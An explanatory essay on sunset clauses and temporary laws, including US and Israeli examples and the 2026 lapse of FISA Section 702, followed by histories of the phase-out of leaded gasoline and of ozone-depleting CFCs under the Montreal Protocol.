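A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Peel's income tax and the American telephone tax had expiry dates, but legislators extended both for decades. Other temporary laws have ended on time, including some that a majority of legislators wanted to keep.

As Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation*, a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens by default. That difference can decide whether the law survives. In the United States, passing or repealing a law normally takes the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of the three can usually keep a permanent law in force by refusing to repeal it, or end a temporary one by refusing to renew it. Suppose the House turns against a surveillance law that the Senate and the president still support. The law would stay in force if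 it were permanent, but would end at its expiry date if it were temporary.

When the first Congress debated whether a law on import duties should expire, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block its repeal. Congress included an expiry date. By contrast, a president can extend a national emergency by publishing a notice, without anyone else's agreement.

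An expiry date can also force a debate without ending the arrangement. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Congress has kept funding an army. Alexander Hamilton argued that the limit would oblige Congress to vote on the army regularly "in the face of their constituents" and would give opponents an occasion to warn the public.

### The arithmetic of repeated renewal

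A law that is very likely to win each renewal may still be unlikely to win all of them. If the chance of renewal is the same each time, the chance of winning ten renewals in a row is that number raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of each renewal | Survives 5 renewals | Survives 10 | Survives 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

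How long a law lasts also depends on the time between renewal votes. If a law has a 0.9 chance of being renewed at each vote, it will probably have ended by the seventh vote. That vote comes after seven years if the legislature votes every year, but after 35 years if it votes every five.

In practice, some laws are more likely to be renewed than others. Suppose half of them have a 0.98 chance at each renewal and the other half have 0.82. The average at the first renewal is still 0.9, but 48% of the laws survive ten renewals, compared with 35% if every law had a 0.9 chance each time. This is because the laws more likely to be renewed make up a growing share of those that remain. A legislature can also end the need for renewals by making a law permanent, as Congress did with the telephone tax in 1990.

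### How often temporary laws expire

The best evidence on ordinary temporary laws comes from Israel. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar‐Siman‐Tov, 2018) examines how the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, used them. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, according to Bar‐Siman‐Tov's summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. Temporary laws also became more common, rising from 3.49% of all laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. The study is better evidence on frequency than the history of any single tax because it did not start from famous cases.

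A law's expiry does not always end the practice it allowed, however. In 2003 the Knesset passed a one-year law that barred most Palestinians from the occupied territories from living in Israel with an Israeli spouse. It renewed the law every year until July 2021, when the renewal vote tied 59 to 59 and the law lapsed. The interior ministry went on holding up applications, and the Knesset passed a similar law in March 2022.

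American states have tried a broader approach, the general sunset law, which makes the legislature review whole agencies on a schedule and renew those it wants to keep. Colorado passed one of the first in 1976, and 36 states had adopted some form of sunset review by 1982. The reviews ended some agencies, but fewer than supporters had hoped. Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that twelve states had abandoned the reviews (cited in Underhill and Ayres 2022, *Sunsets Are for Suckers*). The reasons included cost, heavy lobbying and low public participation. According to *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones 2026), earlier studies had found that legislatures mostly renewed agencies out of the inertia the reviews were supposed to overcome, and that states with more sunset provisions did not spend less.

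Quandt and Jones themselves reach a more favourable conclusion. Their study, published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025, covers the states from 1963 to 2022 and separates sunsets on agencies from sunsets on rules. They compared the change in economic output per person in states that adopted sunset laws with the change in states that did not. One estimate is a gain of 59.8%, or $14,000 a person. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt gives a gain of about 27% within ten years and says that the effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" when they exclude poorly matched states.

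These estimates are too large to take at face value. Output per person in the United States has typically grown by about 2% a year, so even a 27% gain would mean that growth more than doubled for a decade because legislatures reviewed their agencies. The method assumes that both groups of states would otherwise have grown alike, but many states adopted these laws in the late 1970s, when high oil prices were enriching some states and hurting others.

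The only robust result for sunsets on rules came from Tennessee, where new rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Quandt and Jones compared Tennessee with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before Tennessee adopted the system, and estimated a gain in economic output of about $3,000 a person. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. Quandt is chief economist at the institute, which promotes sunset laws. Economic output also doesn't measure how many agencies or rules ended.

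### American laws that lapsed or became permanent

The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the federal government. It was due to expire when President John Adams's term ended in March 1801, so his party could not be prosecuted under it if an opponent succeeded him. His opponent Thomas Jefferson won the election, and the Act expired on schedule. Jefferson pardoned those convicted under it, and decades later Congress repaid some of the fines.

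The federal assault weapons ban shows how much it can matter whether a law ends or continues by default. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. President George W. Bush said he would sign an extension, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add one to another gun bill. But the Senate then rejected the whole bill, the House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed that September. If the ban had been permanent, opponents would have needed to get a repeal through a Senate in which most members had just voted to keep it. Since it lapsed, supporters have needed to pass a new law, and although the House passed one in 2022, the Senate did not.

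The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, had a more mixed history. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept expiry dates on the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones, and renewed them repeatedly. These two powers lapsed for a day in June 2015, until Congress restored them in a law that also ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, and the two houses failed to agree on a renewal that year, but investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the lapse.

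Expiry dates on tax cuts often have more to do with budget rules than with doubts about the policy. A special procedure lets the Senate pass a tax bill by a simple majority, but generally not if the bill would add to deficits beyond the years the budget covers. Congress therefore set the tax cuts of 2001 to expire at the end of 2010. It extended them for two years, then made them permanent in January 2013 for all but the highest earners.

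The 2017 tax cuts also had expiry dates, which lowered their projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to figures that Underhill and Ayres report. Critics said at the time that this hid the true cost because a later Congress would probably extend the cuts. In July 2025 Congress made most of the expiring individual income tax cuts permanent. Letting them lapse would have raised taxes for most households at once, and few voters would have noticed a direct benefit.

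### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. This includes these foreigners' messages with Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new date at each renewal.

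Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, for the first time in its history, after Congress failed to renew it. In April, opponents who wanted a warrant requirement had limited Congress to a ten-day extension (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official with no intelligence background, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies, and Democratic support for the law collapsed. On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

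The surveillance continued anyway. By law, court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. After that date, they would generally need a court order for each target. In this report's terms, repeal came at least nine months before cessation.

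Congress may restore the law before then. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes office in January, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Some members hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but this was still undecided as of November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

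The earlier deadlines had already changed the programme. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal rules for approving searches into law. Searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal cannot explain the whole fall, because the FBI already had the rules. But opponents would have had less leverage over a permanent law.

### Does an expiry date help a law to pass?

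Gersen defends temporary laws as a response to newly recognised risks, such as terrorism after 2001. Legislators know least about such a risk when they first act. An expiry date lets them pass a law quickly and reconsider it when they know more. Because they expect a chance to revise the law, they also have less reason to overreact out of fear of doing too little. Gersen thinks temporary laws should be the normal choice in some policy areas, though he concedes that they may be easier to pass and that legislators may debate them less thoroughly at renewal.

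Temporary laws are criticized mainly because they are easier to pass. Opponents may accept a law because it is temporary, and a later legislature may then make it permanent. Underhill and Ayres report that Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied 1,025 randomly selected bills from the Congress of 2007–2009. Of the bills with an expiry date, 13% became law, compared with 5% of the others. Congress has to pass certain temporary measures, such as spending bills, which may explain part of that gap. Fagan and Bilgel's statistical model estimated a smaller effect, with the expiry date itself raising a bill's chance of passing by about 60%.

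Whether this leads to more lasting laws depends on how many the legislature later makes permanent. Suppose 100 bills would produce five laws if they were permanent and eight if they had expiry dates, a 60% increase. If the legislature later makes six of the eight permanent, there will be one more lasting law than if the bills had been permanent from the start, but if it makes only four permanent, there will be one fewer.

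Underhill and Ayres tested whether expiry dates change people's opinions of proposed laws. In 2019 they had 1,639 American adults each read about one proposed law on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral. It either had no expiry date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless a government department certified that it had worked.

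Neither kind of expiry date raised support overall, though the expiry dates did make people more confident that Congress would drop a law that failed. Both kinds raised support for the conservative laws, mainly among liberals, while conservatives did not become more willing to support the liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker effect" because only one side compromised. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence on overall support, because the difference was only marginally significant in the simpler analysis and the study was too small to measure effects within each political group reliably. The participants were also online volunteers, not legislators bargaining over a bill.

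### What makes an expiry date work

That confidence is most justified when the law gets a real review, renewal requires an active vote, and somebody gains if the law lapses.

A sunset review needs evidence and time. In Texas, each agency first evaluates itself, then the staff of a sunset commission analyse its performance and costs, and the commission holds public hearings, according to West Virginia University's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). The results must also be able to affect the decision on renewal. The assault weapons ban called for a study of its effect on crime, but renewal did not depend on the findings. A clause that ends a law unless an evaluation shows that it worked would tie renewal to the findings, but such clauses are still uncommon.

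The people who use a power should not be the ones who decide whether to renew it. A 2025 order by President Trump told federal agencies to put expiry dates on many energy regulations. According to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025), an agency can extend a rule's expiry date by up to five years at a time, as often as it thinks appropriate, after inviting public comments. An agency can therefore keep its own rule without anyone else's approval.

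A single vote to renew many rules can also fail for reasons unrelated to the rules' merits. Idaho's legislature used to renew all of the state's regulations, more than 8,000 pages, every year. In 2019 the two houses quarrelled and adjourned without renewing them. The governor reissued most of the rules himself and let others expire, so the choice of which to keep passed from the legislature to him.

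Somebody also has to want the law gone badly enough to resist pressure to renew it. Gun owners did in 2004, and so did privacy campaigners in 2026. Texas plumbers, by contrast, protested in 2019 when the legislature failed to renew the board that licensed them. Governor Greg Abbott then kept the board going for two years under emergency powers he had invoked after Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

Legislators may gain more from the threat that a law will lapse than from its lapsing. The law professor Rebecca Kysar, whom Underhill and Ayres cite, argues that expiry dates let legislators extract concessions from interest groups that depend on renewal. This gives those legislators a reason to keep renewing the law without making it permanent.

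## Withdrawing a harmful product: leaded gasoline

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters renew it, whereas a company can usually keep selling a product until somebody shows that it does harm. For leaded gasoline, that took about half a century, largely because the companies selling it also paid for most of the research on its safety.

### Why refiners added lead

Engine knock is the violent vibration that occurs when fuel in a cylinder burns too early. Octane measures a fuel's resistance to knock, and higher octane allows more powerful engines. On December 9, 1921, a team of chemists at General Motors (GM), led by Thomas Midgley, found that adding a few grams of the compound tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline stopped knock. Midgley later helped develop CFCs.

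A penny's worth of lead could treat a gallon of gasoline, but blending in 10–20% alcohol also reduced knock, as did benzene. Midgley had described both alternatives in a 1922 paper, according to *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005). In 1925 he nevertheless told chemists that lead was the only material available. The lead additive was more profitable for GM and its partners, who held the patents on its use. Midgley calculated in 1923 that they could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make about $36 million a year.

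GM at first saw lead partly as a stopgap. Many experts expected oil to run short within decades, and high-compression engines could later switch to alcohol. But companies found new oil fields in the late 1920s, and by then lead was too profitable to give up.

### Kehoe's rule

Several scientists warned GM about tetraethyl lead before it went on sale in February 1923. When the Surgeon General asked about the risk to the public, Midgley replied that "no actual experimental data has been taken". GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study exhaust fumes. In 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, obtained a contract that let it approve the Bureau's papers before publication, as Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?*.

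That October, five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Several more had already died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey, though historians' counts differ. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines then reported that exhaust fumes posed little danger, but critics pointed out that it had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages.

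Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference for that month. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised Ethyl, promised that the company would stop selling the additive at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, instead wanted such substances kept off the market until their makers proved them harmless.

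Kehoe's rule was arguably reasonable, since most of the public health experts at the conference also thought a ban needed firm evidence, and saving oil seemed urgent. But the rule could protect the public only if independent researchers looked for harm and everyone agreed on what would count as proof.

A committee of medical experts then studied the question for seven months. It compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline with others who did not, 252 men in all, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee knew that its study was too short to detect slow poisoning, so it warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research. The Public Health Service instead left the research to the industry, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998). Sales resumed in June 1926.

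The 1925 suspension stopped all sales of leaded gasoline, which was easy because the product had been on sale for only two years. Within about a decade, nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

### How the evidence changed

The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory, paid his salary and financed most of his work. He argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. The US guideline for identifying children with high exposure is now 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

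Kehoe's main error was to treat typical lead levels as natural ones. Everyone he could test had grown up around industrial lead, including the subjects he considered unexposed. The geochemist Clair Patterson discovered the problem while using lead to estimate the age of the Earth, because lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech, where he worked. The industry attacked his findings, and he lost research funding.

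Patterson had shown that people's exposure was unnatural, but not how much it harmed them. Herbert Needleman measured lead in children's baby teeth, which record past exposure better than blood does. He reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests and behaved worse in school, though none had obvious signs of poisoning. Critics with ties to the industry twice accused him of misconduct, and official inquiries cleared him both times.

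Later studies supported him and suggested that lead has no safe threshold. One estimated that a child loses 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30, according to *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*. By that estimate, most of the loss occurs far below Kehoe's threshold.

Ethyl never kept the promise Kehoe made in 1925. As late as 1975, a defender of lead additives wrote that the search for evidence against them had "produced nothing of substance".

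### How the United States removed the lead

The decisive change began with limits on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. Carmakers chose to meet the limits with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Lead ruins the converters, so GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed gasoline without lead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline, and most new cars used it from the 1975 model year.

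Lead would have disappeared slowly as people scrapped their old cars, so the EPA issued a separate health rule in December 1973 to speed this up. Bridbord and Hanson, who did most of the writing of the rule, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that they were in their first full-time jobs and that colleagues expected them to fail. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges struck down the rule. In March 1976 the full appeals court reinstated it, holding that the Act allowed the EPA to act on a risk without proof of actual harm. The decision removed the main protection that Kehoe's rule had given the industry, three years before Needleman's best-known study.

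The table gives the limits for large refineries, from Newell and Rogers (2003), *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*.

| From | Average grams of lead per gallon | Gasoline counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 | All |
| October 1980 | 0.5 | All |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded only |

The 1982 limit was stricter than the one before it, although it looks looser, because refiners could no longer offset heavily leaded gasoline by making more unleaded. The Reagan administration had planned to relax the rules, but new health evidence and public opposition changed its mind. Some large refiners also came to oppose weaker rules, which would have helped their competitors, because they had already invested in equipment to replace lead.

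The EPA let refineries trade lead credits from late 1982. Suppose two refineries each made a million gallons of leaded gasoline when the limit was 1.1 grams of lead a gallon. If one used only 0.8 grams a gallon, it could sell the other the right to use the 300,000 grams it had saved. The second refinery could then use 1.4 grams a gallon, and the average would still be 1.1. Credits usually cost less than a cent a gram at first, so the second refinery would pay under $3,000. In 1985 refineries could also save credits for use by the end of 1987.

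Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and saving credits cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. Trading and saving also made enforcement harder. Hundreds of service stations found they could earn credits by diluting leaded gasoline with alcohol, and their error-filled reports overwhelmed the EPA's computer system.

By one estimate that Newell and Rogers cite, the health rules accounted for about 36% of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, and the replacement of old cars accounted for most of the rest. Congress banned the little leaded gasoline still sold for road vehicles, effective January 1996.

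### Was the reversal slow and costly?

Once the government began to act, the lead content of American gasoline fell by more than 98% between 1970 and 1986, according to Kovarik. People often describe the removal of lead as slow and costly, and it was slow if measured from the first warnings in 1922 to the 1996 ban.

Removing the lead was cheap. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the EPA's analysis of the 1986 limit, estimated the following effects for that year.

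| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra refining costs | 608 |
| Savings on vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Savings on fuel | 187 |
| Savings on children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Benefits of reducing other pollutants | 222 |
| Benefits of lower adult blood pressure | 5,897 |

Lead corroded exhaust systems and spark plugs, so the savings on maintenance and fuel alone exceeded the refining costs. The blood pressure figure was the least certain, and the EPA did not rely on it because the research was new. Without it, the benefits were still about three times the costs. The analysis also left out lasting harm to children's intelligence.

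At the hearings on the first health rule, industry opponents warned that it would endanger as many as 50 refineries. Bridbord and Hanson write that only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. But they were defending their own rule, and Newell and Rogers think the later limits helped drive many very small refineries out of business. Those refineries were also losing favourable treatment under federal oil controls at the time, so the causes are hard to separate.

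Keeping lead in gasoline probably cost far more than removing it sooner would have. McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded gasoline had deprived Americans alive in 2015 of 824 million IQ points, according to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*. At only $1,000 each, those points would be worth $824 billion. Lead did save refiners money. If replacing it had cost two cents a gallon, roughly the most that the EPA's 1985 evidence suggested, and Americans had bought 100 billion gallons every year, fifty years without lead would have cost $100 billion. The comparison is rough, because replacing lead might have cost more with older technology. But Americans bought far less than 100 billion gallons a year for most of the period, and the IQ estimate leaves out heart disease and everyone who had died by 2015.

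### The rest of the world

In 1986, Japan became the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. In 2002, drivers in 117 countries could still buy it. By then the harm was well established, and refiners elsewhere had been making unleaded gasoline for decades. Many governments were still unsure about the cost, the alternatives and the effect on refineries and older cars, according to EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*.

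That year UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, helped form a partnership of governments, oil companies and campaigners to remove the remaining lead. It paid for blood tests, published evidence that unleaded fuel would not damage engines, and helped African refineries convert. All of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded gasoline by 2006. The remaining countries took another 15 years. In some of them, Innospec, the last maker of tetraethyl lead, resisted the partnership. Innospec pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq. Algeria's filling stations were the last to stop selling leaded gasoline, in July 2021.

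UNEP says that ending leaded gasoline prevents 1.2 million early deaths and saves $2.4 trillion a year. The figures come from a study at California State University. The dollar total includes medical bills, lost wages and the cost of imprisoning people, which is counted on the theory that childhood lead exposure makes adults more violent. Researchers disagree about how strongly lead affects crime. Any such total also depends on a guess about how much lead people would otherwise still be breathing, so it is better evidence that the benefits are large than of their exact size.

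### What remains

Lead in people's blood falls quickly after a ban. In Shanghai, which began to phase out leaded gasoline in 1997, the share of children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8% to 25.7% within a year, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. By 2006 it was 5.8%.

Repairing the damage has been much less successful. Lead stays in city soil, where children can still swallow it, and in the bones of people who absorbed it decades ago. No treatment restores the intelligence a child has lost to lead. The estimate by McFarland and colleagues averages about two and a half IQ points lost per American alive in 2015, counting those born after the phase-out.

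Some small piston-engine aircraft still use leaded fuel because their engines need very high octane. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration and industry groups set a goal of ending its use in the United States by the end of 2030. A 2024 law requires airports that already sold leaded fuel to keep it available until then, unless they can offer an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all of these aircraft.

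## Ending a cause and undoing its effects: CFCs and the ozone layer

Like lead in soil and bones, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, persist long after countries stop using them, and scientists can calculate roughly how long. The calculation separates emissions, which people can stop, from the gas already in the air, which declines at its own pace. Countries have almost entirely ended the uses that released CFCs, but full recovery of the ozone layer is still a few decades away, as Steinbrecht (2026) notes.

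Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, and his colleagues developed CFCs in 1928 for use in refrigerators. Earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide were poisonous, while CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronic parts.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs reach the stratosphere because almost nothing lower down breaks them apart. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, and two reactions follow:

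Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine. The ozone has become ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine can destroy another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

The damage is worst over Antarctica because of the cold. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere (NOAA, 2026). Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks and a "hole" opens. The hole's size therefore depends on each year's weather as well as on the amount of chlorine.

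### How long the gas lasts

If emissions stop completely, the amount of a gas left after *t* years is

C(t) = C₀ · exp(−t/τ)

where C₀ is the amount at the start and τ is the average lifetime of a molecule in the atmosphere. The lifetime is about 52 years for CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, and about 102 years for CFC-12, which they used mainly in refrigeration. After 50 years, exp(−50/52) = 0.38 of the CFC-11 would remain, and exp(−50/102) = 0.61 of the CFC-12.

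| Years after emissions stop | CFC-11 left | CFC-12 left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 91% |
| 25 | 62% | 78% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 15% | 38% |

Old equipment and the foam in buildings still leak CFCs. Engineers can collect and destroy the CFCs that remain inside them, and in November 2026 governments approved another method of doing so, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties. Nobody has a practical way to remove the CFCs already in the air, because they are so dilute. Even CFC-12, the most abundant, makes up only about one in two billion molecules of air.

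### From a prediction to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy ozone. They predicted this from the chemistry and the buildup of CFCs in the air, and had not observed any loss. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In 1925 Ethyl had made a similar promise about leaded gasoline.

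Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, since manufacturers could switch to other propellants, pumps or roll-on sticks. American consumers were already buying fewer spray cans when regulators banned CFCs from nearly all of them in 1978. The ban did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents. As those uses grew, world CFC production rose again in the 1980s.

Meanwhile, the case for further action seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences predicted in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone, but by 1984 its estimate was 2–4%. By then DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes.

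In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, and agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Research aircraft were flying into it that month to collect what became the main evidence that chlorine was the cause. Under the rule that had protected leaded gasoline, governments would have waited for the results. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later,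 after a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### Why halving production was not enough

Cutting emissions of a gas reduces the amount in the atmosphere only if less enters than breaks down. In the mid-1980s the amount of CFC-12 in the atmosphere was growing by about 4% a year. CFC-12 has a lifetime of 102 years, so about 1% of it broke down each year, and emissions must have equalled about 5% of the amount already there. If emissions had been halved, they would still have added about 2.5% a year, and the amount would have kept growing. Governments had to cut emissions by about 80% just to stop the growth.

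They soon went further than the original treaty.

| Meeting | What governments agreed on CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve production and use by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 in richer countries and by 2010 in poorer ones |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Bring the date for richer countries forward to 1996 |

Richer countries ended CFC production, apart from a few exempt uses, 22 years after the first warning, compared with 74 years for leaded gasoline in the United States. Delay would have been very harmful. In a 2009 NASA simulation in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

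### What made the treaty work

The Montreal Protocol was designed to change as evidence came in. Three standing panels review the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who can tell governments which uses have a workable replacement.

Governments can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every member without further ratification. If members cannot all agree, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

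The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. A country that refused to join could not buy CFCs from members or sell to them, so staying out became less attractive as membership grew.

Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and were only starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the added cost of switching. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

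Ending CFC production was easier because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1985 most uses of CFCs still had no available substitute, though people often say otherwise. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market, and the treaty created one. The companies could also expect higher profits on new, patented chemicals than on cheap CFCs, whereas the producers of lead additives had no comparable product to sell instead. Historians disagree about how much the prospect of higher profits influenced DuPont.

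Ozone-depleting chemicals are still hard to replace in a few uses. Aircraft carry halon 1301, a related chemical containing bromine, to put out engine and cargo fires. Delegates were still discussing this use in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

### The return of CFC-11

In 2018 scientists at NOAA and elsewhere reported that world emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, even though governments had reported almost no production since 2010 and leaks from old foam should have been declining.

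Researchers traced much of the gas to eastern China using stations in South Korea and Japan, which recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from there. By combining these measurements with models of the winds, they estimated that the region's emissions had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40–60% of the global increase. Investigators from a campaign group found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they preferred CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. China's government raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

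The episode shows that production of a banned product can resume if the product remains useful and easy to make, and that a country can stop it again within a few years once others can prove what is happening. Nobody located the source of the rest of the increase in emissions, because most of the world has no monitoring station close enough to trace emissions to a region.

### Substitutes that warmed the climate

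Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, long the standard coolant in car air conditioners, warms the climate about as much as 1,500 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

In 2016 the treaty's members agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to cut HFC production and use by 80–85% by the late 2040s. They could use the treaty's existing panels, fund and trade rules, even though HFCs barely affect ozone. Switching from CFCs to HFCs was still much better for the climate than keeping CFCs, which are stronger greenhouse gases. According to estimates reported by IISD, a policy institute, the treaty's original measures will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050, and the Kigali Amendment a further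 0.3–0.5°C.

The air also contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports can explain. HFC-23 is a by-product of making one of the HCFCs and is among the most potent greenhouse gases that the treaty covers. In November 2026 the treaty's members asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily.

### Leaks from exempt uses

The treaty never limited ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. A feedstock turns into something else, so in principle little of it escapes. In the 1990s the technology panel estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5% of what they produced, and it expected feedstock production to decline.

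Feedstock losses and feedstock use were both higher than expected. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% of feedstock is typically lost: 2.5% during production, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% when factories convert it. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024.

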